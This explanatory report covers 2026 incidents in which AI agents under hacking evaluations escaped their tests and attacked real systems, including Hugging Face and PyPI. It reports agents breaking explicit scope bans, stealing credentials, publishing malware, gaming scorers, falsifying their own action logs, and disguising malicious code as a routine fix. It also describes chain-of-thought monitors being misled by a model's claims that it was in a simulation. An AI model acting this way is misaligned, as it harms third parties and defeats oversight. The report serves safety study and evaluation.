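# Unexpected hacking ability and unrequested sub-goals in frontier AI models

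## How are AI models tested for hacking, and what counts as an action nobody asked for?

AI companies and government institutes test new AI models for their ability to break into computer systems, often before release, to learn what protections each model needs. In 2026, several of these tests went wrong when models left the exercise and reached the open internet. In some cases they entered the systems of real companies or tried to manipulate real people. Nobody had instructed the models to do any of this. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of such cases, as has the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. The accounts provide evidence about how good the models had become at hacking and why they used the skill where they did.

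In one of the smaller cases, AISI gave a model a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and it wrote a program, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and used it to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it could have succeeded against less carefully built systems.

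### The parts of a hacking test

The model in that case was working as an agent, which means it worked through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent writes out an action, software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and it picks its next action. This can go on for hours. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the runs in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

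Most of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In the usual form, which Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent gets a fictional scenario, learns that the flag is on another machine on the network, and has to break in and fetch it by whatever method it can find. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network where the agent has to chain many such steps. One of AISI's ranges imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

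A scorer, the program or model that decides whether an agent has passed a task, then checks the result. For a capture-the-flag test, it only has to compare two strings. This makes scoring easy and hard to dispute, but the comparison doesn't show how the agent got the flag, so an agent that found the answer on a website gets the same mark as one that broke into the target.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside. The model itself usually runs elsewhere. AISI's testing software, for example, stays outside the sandbox and sends in commands at the model's request. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on which tools the agent has, barriers that stop it from taking over the host machine, and limits on what it can reach over the network. A sandbox can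 be strict in one of these respects and permissive in another, so an agent can reach the internet without escaping the sandbox. In July 2026, agents under test at AISI acted against real people over a connection that the testers had deliberately enabled. In the Anthropic cases, somebody had left the connection open by mistake. In the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI attributes mainly to an unreleased internal research model, the agents instead gained internet access by exploiting flaws in the infrastructure around them.

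Scope means the systems and methods a task allows, whether the testers state these limits in the instructions or only intend them. Much of the disagreement about these cases is over limits the testers intended but did not state.

Nothing blocked the agents because testers often switch off cyber classifiers, the filters that released products usually include to block dangerous hacking activity. AISI's *Incident Report* on the July events explains that the institute wants to know the most a model can do, and a blocked attempt would reveal little about the model. The agents had internet access because a human attacker would have it and because they needed to download tools. Switching off a filter does not undo a model's safety training. Anthropic notes that the models in its incidents still had theirs, so only that training and whatever isolation the sandbox provided protected strangers' computers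 from the agents. The company also holds that the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the behaviour, which is a reason to treat these cases as evidence about models more than about products.

AISI has since changed one of these two habits. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest hacking tests, then introduced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tasks. But AISI still disables the filters, and did so again for the tests on its hardest range so far, which it published on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

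To find out why an agent did something, investigators mostly read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works. This is useful but not fully reliable. AISI found that models often took a forbidden shortcut without any reasoning about it, and that in other cases a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. In July, Anthropic relied on what its models had written to describe what they had believed, and in September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

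The test in AISI's opening case was an impossible task, one that an agent cannot solve in the intended way, usually because of an error in its design or setup. Researchers sometimes build such tasks on purpose, because an agent can then pass only by taking a shortcut. Errors in the tasks probably contributed to the behaviour AISI saw. In some of the July runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that no legitimate solution existed. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

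### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right steps, so the method suits work where checking a result is easier than writing out how to reach it. Developers have come to rely on it for complex tasks such as software development. The training strengthens whatever worked, including steps the developers never thought of. An unspecified sub-goal is an intermediate aim that a model adopts to finish its task, although no instruction mentions it. Most are harmless and many are necessary. For example, an agent that has to fetch a flag must first find out which machines are on the network. Getting a program to run on an outside service, as AISI's agent did, was also an unspecified sub-goal.

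Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model told to repair a program until it passes its tests might disable the tests instead. If the scorer accepts this, training reinforces it. Writing in late 2025 for the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman reported similar behaviour when trained models were evaluated. Some models removed checks so that faulty code would pass. In hacking tests, some crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and the scorer counted the crash as a success. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming. They distinguish it from solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer, for instance in a published walkthrough. An ordinary test does not alter the model, so it cannot reinforce these strategies, but NIST raises the possibility that models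 learned them in training.

### Capability and propensity

Testing a model's capability, or what it can do, requires different experiments from testing its propensity, or what it tends to do when left to choose. AISI tested capability for its April results on Mythos Preview by explicitly directing the model to attack and giving it network access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested propensity. It used 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target described as in scope and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and counted how often eight models targeted outsiders such as the maintainers of public software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Better training may explain it,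 but Mythos 5.1 also suspected far more often that someone was testing its conduct, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

In practice, hacking ability and good conduct are hard to measure separately. A raw pass rate includes tasks a model passed by cheating, so *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports three numbers for each model: the share of tasks it passed, the share it passed without any sign of cheating, and the share on which it tried to cheat, successfully or not. Only the second comes close to measuring capability. A model may also look restrained because it got stuck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the 100 simulated challenges, but Järviniemi and colleagues read its chain of thought and found that its main reasons for not proceeding were practical obstacles rather than concerns about harm or scope. Its score of zero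 is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks, since a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have delivered an attack.

### Three kinds of unrequested action

"Nobody asked for it" covers quite different situations, depending on what the instructions contained and what the testers had in mind.

Sometimes an agent uses **a method its instructions neither required nor ruled out**. Capture-the-flag tests depend on this, since a test that prescribed the method would measure very little. Zero Energy, the range AISI described in December, has no planted way in, so any agent that solves it has found a route the range's designers did not plan. AISI rightly reports this as a capability result.

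An agent may also use **a means outside the intended but unstated scope**. AISI's July test is the clearest example. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, according to OpenAI's account of third-party tests (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies. Although the prompt did not prohibit this, AISI classed it as unsanctioned because the accounts and services were real, lay beyond the simulated network and were not necessary for the task.

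The third possibility is **a means that was explicitly forbidden**. Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models the same 23 challenges with no ban on cheating, with a plain ban, and with a ban that threatened automatic failure. Looking up a published solution breaks a written rule in the last two versions but not in the first. Attempts to cheat fell from 33.0% of tasks without a ban to 8.5% under the strictest one. I think this drop suggests that much of the cheating happened because the instructions didn't forbid it. In some runs, though, the model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

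Organisations define cheating and unrequested actions differently. AISI counts any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules as cheating. By that standard, every model it tested cheated in some runs, and the rates for the five models listed in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses "unsanctioned" for actions beyond the intended scope. NIST considers only the evaluator's intent, not whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was off limits. That works for NIST's purpose, because a flag copied from a website spoils the measurement however the agent read the rules. But it is a poor standard for judging conduct, because an agent has only its instructions and what it can infer from them.

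The hard part is deciding how much an agent should infer. In the tests behind Anthropic's incidents, the prompt falsely stated that the agent had no internet access, and it set no limits on where to look for the flag. That statement did not prohibit internet use, and it gave an agent that reached a live website some reason to think the site was part of the simulation. This excuse becomes weaker as the agent sees more evidence that the systems are real. In one run, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a real public registry. Anthropic wrote that a human participant going to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. AISI's opening case is easier to judge, because trying to get into the examiner's own systems is outside the intended scope however the instructions were worded. AISI's published account does not quote those instructions, so it is unclear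 whether the agent also broke a written rule.

### What "surprising to developers" can mean

Calling an ability surprising may mean that developers did not set out to train it. For example, a model might learn to write and repair software and turn out to be good at breaking into it. Settling such a claim requires the training records, which outsiders rarely see. Järviniemi and colleagues list the lack of such information as a limitation of their investigation.

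A developer can also deliberately train a model for hacking and still misjudge how good it will become, or how soon. The evidence for such a misjudgment would be a dated forecast to compare with the results. Hacking ability has improved fast enough to make these errors easy. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and a year later AISI measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

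Surprise that models use their hacking abilities without prompting is a separate matter, because it concerns propensity. AISI had expected its agents to fetch tools from the internet but not to target real people, and it conceded that their actions reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI (2026) would expect alignment training to make a model act as intended and respect its limits, and it had not previously been clear to AISI that models with this training needed explicit instructions against such actions. Anthropic similarly admitted that its checks before release had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

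A case can be surprising in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models entered three organisations' systems using basic, well-known techniques. By 2026 nobody testing these models would have doubted that they could do this, but Anthropic's tests had not shown that they would do it to a third party's system during an exercise.

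## What did OpenAI's models do on their way to Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each agent had been assigned one program to attack, unrelated to Hugging Face, while working alone in a sandbox. Many of the tasks probably couldn't be solved in the intended way. The agents reached Hugging Face by pursuing a series of sub-goals that nobody had assigned them. They looked for help, found one another, reached the internet, collected other people's login details, and used these to get into the production systems that run Hugging Face's service. Hundreds of agents contributed, each building on what others had found, so these steps overlapped in time.

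Most of what is publicly known comes from two investigations whose results appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own findings, and a longer OpenAI technical report adds a timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' messages and transcripts to reconstruct what they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

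### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents later found and read the paper describing it, which the developer Simon Willison dates to 11 May 2026. In each task, the agent gets a program with a specified vulnerability and has to build a working attack that uses it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI used the tasks to measure its models' maximum hacking ability. After a security problem forced it to rebuild part of the test environment, OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Many of the agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

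According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the one intended vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. Getting the flag another way was therefore explicitly forbidden, which makes this case clearer than the AISI and Anthropic cases, where much depended on unwritten limits. But Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions without quoting them in full, so it is unclear whether the instructions covered systems outside the test.

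OpenAI also meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The sandbox had one opening, an internal service from which agents could install software packages. This service could reach the internet to fetch packages, and all the agents shared it.

The tests ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The cyber classifiers were off, as is usual in such tests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its released models and its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI already used software to monitor many of its models' chains of thought, but says it did not use that software on these tests.

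The absence of product safeguards seems to have made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves, and it calls similar experiments with its coding product preliminary.

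The agents in the attack ran on two models. About 95% ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI calls IM1 and Wijk and colleagues call HPIM. It is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues understand that it was not trained to comply with every request or built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, though here it ran without its classifiers.

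### From a stuck task to a message board

The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its vulnerability could not yield the flag, because the target program discarded the relevant output. It had also spent about seven hours searching the package service for code or information that might help. It noticed that agents in other sandboxes were using the same service and that it could leave short texts there for them to see, so it posted a request for ideas.

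OpenAI had asked this agent to attack one program by itself, but it was now looking for another agent that might already have the answer. Others responded quickly, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

A smaller board had appeared elsewhere in the same service about five hours before the main one, and agents had improvised similar boards during training since May. The agent that started the main board did not know of the smaller July board, and apparently did not realise that its own message had drawn the other agents in. It wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

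Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task, including the impossible ones. They could have submitted the flag and stopped, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked nothing else. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended vulnerability. They therefore moved from finding the flag to a new sub-goal, making a forbidden solution look like a permitted one.

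Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face was aimed at defeating a check that did not exist. The agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, alter the record of their own actions, and interfere with the scoring itself. They made progress on all three but, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, had found no general method by 13 July.

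The board also changed how the agents organised their work. About ten hours after it opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the second agent began assigning work to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for holding or vetoing one another's actions, but these sometimes failed. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

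Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the other agents. By this stage, agents often got their next task from another agent, and Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have interpreted these requests as instructions. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long run. One example was getting information about the scorer, which runs only after an agent has submitted its answer and shut down. An agent working alone could never have seen this information, but an agent in the group could leave behind a program that reported what happened to the board, where the agents still running could read it.

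### From the internet to Hugging Face

Agents at OpenAI had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May. After the company rebuilt the package service in early July, OpenAI dates the first successful visit to an outside website to 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first message on any of that week's boards. The new board later helped agents share ways onto the internet, but they did not need it to get there. They exploited previously unknown flaws in shared software to find material relevant to their tasks. OpenAI had not provided a connection or told them to look for one.

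On 9 July the agents obtained a more convenient connection by breaking into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. (Modal says its own platform was not compromised.) The application ran CyberGym, a test closely related to ExploitGym, and the agent that found it looked for a solution that an earlier run might have left behind. It found nothing useful, but the agents now controlled a machine with open internet access, which they used as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

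Agents had been trying to fetch material for their tasks from Hugging Face since 8 July. On 9 July, the agent that founded the board noticed that the site hosted a dataset with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym. The dataset's owner had to approve anyone who wanted to see it, so the agent asked the board whether anyone had login details. At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, another agent found working user credentials that someone had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them for the others. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with permission to write to the site.

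Some agents then took a more ordinary route and asked for access to restricted datasets. A few received it, but others got no reply or were rejected as bots by Hugging Face's systems. At least one agent made its request with a stolen login, which it chose because the account looked well established. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four outside services during the incident.

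Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the ExploitGym test, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were primarily after information about the scorer. In both accounts, they were using Hugging Face to pass the test.

The intrusion began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when one of Hugging Face's production servers first returned internal data to an agent. The data soon included credentials for the company's own systems. After a second agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined. At 16:07 an agent ran its own commands on a production server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

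By the end, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and private network. On 12 July they copied a private 731 MB CyberGym file, the kind of material they had originally been looking for. On 13 July they modified a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software that never went into use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the site's public models and datasets.

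### How many agents took part

About 700 agents joined the attack. They included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July.

The 90% figure measures how readily agents joined in once they were on a board full of others doing the same. It does not estimate how often the model attacks third parties. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board, so most were not involved. Those that found the board had usually been looking for a way around a task they could not solve.

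GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack and about 10% (122 of 1,196) of the transcripts that OpenAI later selected by searching for use of the board. We can't tell from these figures whether Sol was less likely to join than the internal research model, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each. Sol's part in the attack was smaller but still substantial. One agent running on it reproduced a break-in that another agent had developed and ran code on a different Hugging Face production server. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

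The attack had mostly died down before anyone stopped it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, since the agents had not discussed being about to run out of budget. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

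### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort through security signals, and several of these signals together revealed the break-in. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. It then used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own machines.

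Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, later put the count at 17,600 actions, most of which failed. It dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. Fortune's longer period probably includes the preparations. The agents got as far as they did partly because they could try thousands of actions and needed only a few to work.

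OpenAI did not connect the announcement with its own tests. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research servers. At 12:03 UTC that day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package service. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but still saw no link to Hugging Face.

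The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. The agents were still active inside OpenAI after the attack, and that activity had triggered the company's alert eight days after the break-in began and six days after Hugging Face ended it.

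OpenAI says the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned the monitors for this retrospective analysis with the incident in mind, so the estimate is better evidence that they would catch a repeat of the July incident than that they would catch something new.

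### How far the two reports can be trusted

Evidence of the intrusion comes from both companies. Hugging Face described the attack before it knew who was responsible, and its account agrees with OpenAI's on the main points. The account of what happened inside OpenAI relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own records. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and it published several details that reflect badly on itself. But it also presents the incident as a rare combination of events, and it had obvious reasons to do so.

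The METR and Redwood investigation is the main check on that account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and their two large bodies of evidence were the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

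The investigators' strongest result is about completeness: they estimate that their final set of transcripts captures a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. During their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and then supplied a much larger set. On the third visit, the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. We can therefore be quite confident in the counts of agents and messages, at least for the main board that week.

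OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything Wijk and colleagues read dates from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and whether the agents had attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face, so Wijk and colleagues cannot confirm OpenAI's account of those matters. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

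OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and withheld some context about how the internal research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also say they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

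A more serious weakness is that the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive when it gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed.

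A count of messages depends little on an AI's judgement, but the claim that few agents tried to deceive humans depends on it heavily. So do the figures for what motivated the agents, which the investigators had no time to inspect closely.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified the recorded result of at least one of its own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts, because Wijk and colleagues believe that a grader checking the agents' conduct would have used the same kind of transcript they had.

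The investigators also could not run the internal research model. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had written and done, but they could not test whether the same model would still look for a way out if it were given a solvable task or explicitly forbidden to touch outside systems.

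## What have models done in other tests that nobody had asked for?

Other incidents give some idea of how much a model's instructions matter, because the models had been told different things about the internet. In several tests, testers told Anthropic and OpenAI models that they had no connection when they did. AISI provided a connection but gave no rules for using it. In one test at Anthropic, a simulated user asked the model to break out.

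In an early example from September 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a capture-the-flag task whose target had failed to start. The model got into the system that managed the test and obtained the flag from there. OpenAI described this as harmless troubleshooting, but also as a case of a model gathering extra resources once its goal had become impossible.

### Told there was no internet

Most of the known break-ins come from hacking tests built by a single supplier, Irregular, which designs and runs them for AI developers. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model had left one of these tests and broken into a real organisation's systems. The tests should have been offline, but a configuration error had left a way onto the internet.

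Anthropic counts four incidents of this kind in seven runs, each caused by a different Claude model. All four models had been falsely told they were offline, and none had a list of the systems in scope.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model attacked the simulated target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else that might belong to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. In about 150 more actions, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. It stopped when the application no longer responded. Opus 4.7 attacked the same business in three other runs of the exercise.

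Anthropic first described this incident on 30 July. It reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, which it called the most serious impact it had found. It did not mention that the model had also changed and deleted records, which became public in September.

Mythos 5 went outside its exercise much sooner, reaching the internet by its 30th action. By its 70th, it had chosen to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so that the fictional target would install it. Anthropic thinks this plan may have been the intended solution, but the registry was the real PyPI, which is open to everybody.

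The model spent most of the run's 1,881 actions on getting the software published. It needed an account on the registry, which required an email address. Registering the email address required a phone number, and the phone number cost money, so the model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. None of this worked, but it eventually found a free email service that the registry accepted. The task didn't mention a phone number or money, but each became a sub-goal because the step before it required it.

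The software stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One of these systems still exposed its owner's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

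In the third incident, an internal Anthropic research model lost its target because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 possible alternatives. It classed some neighbouring systems as belonging to other participants in the exercise, broke into them, downloaded files and left behind a script for controlling a machine remotely. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company and declared it out of scope.

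In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign because its most recent model had behaved best. The September results weaken that interpretation. Researchers restarted the run from the moment when the model recognised the company and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these attempts, so it may have backed off in the original run by chance.

The fourth incident is the oldest, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and realised that it could no longer solve the task. It tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. After seven more attempts to abort, the model eventually found the open connection and got into a machine that belonged to an outside party. It gained administrator rights, collected more credentials and read one person's private information,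 continuing until it had used up its token budget. Anthropic is less concerned about this case because the model had tried to stop. That seems a fair judgement of the model, but it doesn't make the breach less serious for the outside party.

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to another route only after the assigned one had failed or disappeared. The exception, Mythos 5, did so when it had barely started.

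#### OpenAI's and Meta's cases

OpenAI's incident at Irregular closely resembles the one with Opus 4.7. According to OpenAI, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. A model that had been told it was offline attacked the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular reported this to OpenAI on 29 July. By then it had found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI did not name the model or give the number of runs.

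The two companies' models may have attacked the same business. The companies' descriptions match, and Opus 4.7 found accounts inside its target whose names referred to capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them. Neither company confirms the connection, and the accounts could equally have come from Anthropic's own repeated runs.

Meta's early statements gave much less detail. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) quotes the company blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular for the model's internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in a third party's service, in Meta's words "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies". Most other details come from anonymous sources in Jyoti Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, who identified the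 model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said it had made changes inside the victim's systems.

In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the disclosure to 5 August and asks, in effect, how Meta decides to relax its safeguards for such tests. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. The case belongs with the others because the test should have been offline, but it is less clear what Meta's model had been told about the internet.

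#### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations affected by its first three incidents. It reached two, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic had found the incidents by reading old records. It began this review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

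In that first review, AI agents searched for the relevant records and missed some, including those containing the January incident. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

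The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* has the order backwards, since Anthropic already knew of all four when it started the large scan. What the scan adds is evidence that incidents this serious were rare at Anthropic, at least in its own records. (AISI's tests took place elsewhere.)

The scan's reliability depends on its AI reviewer. The reviewer did find the four known cases, which counts in its favour, but a reviewer that reads a model's written reasoning can evidently be misled by it. Anthropic also tested a different monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50% of them.

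Anthropic also checked its July claim that the safeguards on its released products would have stopped these attacks. The results support this claim for the cyber classifiers, which flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three runs tested. A single flag is enough to end a session. A second safeguard, which reviews the actions of Anthropic's coding agent before they run, did worse. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like a normal exercise.

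#### Does one faulty supplier explain it?

The Next Web argues that the common supplier makes this a supply-chain problem "rather than four independent model failures". The argument has some merit, because one configuration error explains why models from three developers reached the internet. Three disclosures in two weeks are therefore weaker evidence of a general trend than they first appeared. Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented its incidents.

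But the error explains only the access, not why Mythos 5 went to such trouble to publish malware or why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company. The supplier also had no part in what happened at AISI. Irregular's own *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* describes the underlying risk. It distinguishes agents that an attacker hijacks from agents that act as the attacker, and treats both as dangers in real deployments.

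### Given access without rules for using it

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes. So its agents could not reason, as the Claude models at Irregular did, that because they had no internet connection, any website they reached must be fake.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. In 10 of these runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is about a fifth of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 1 of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs on the other five models. These rates are rough because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and some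 agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

#### The attempt to deceive a software maintainer

The long effort was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code and review each other's changes. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, a Mythos 5 agent found the project while searching the web for terms from its task and apparently believed, wrongly, that it was related to the exercise. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then submitted its malicious code as a routine bug fix.

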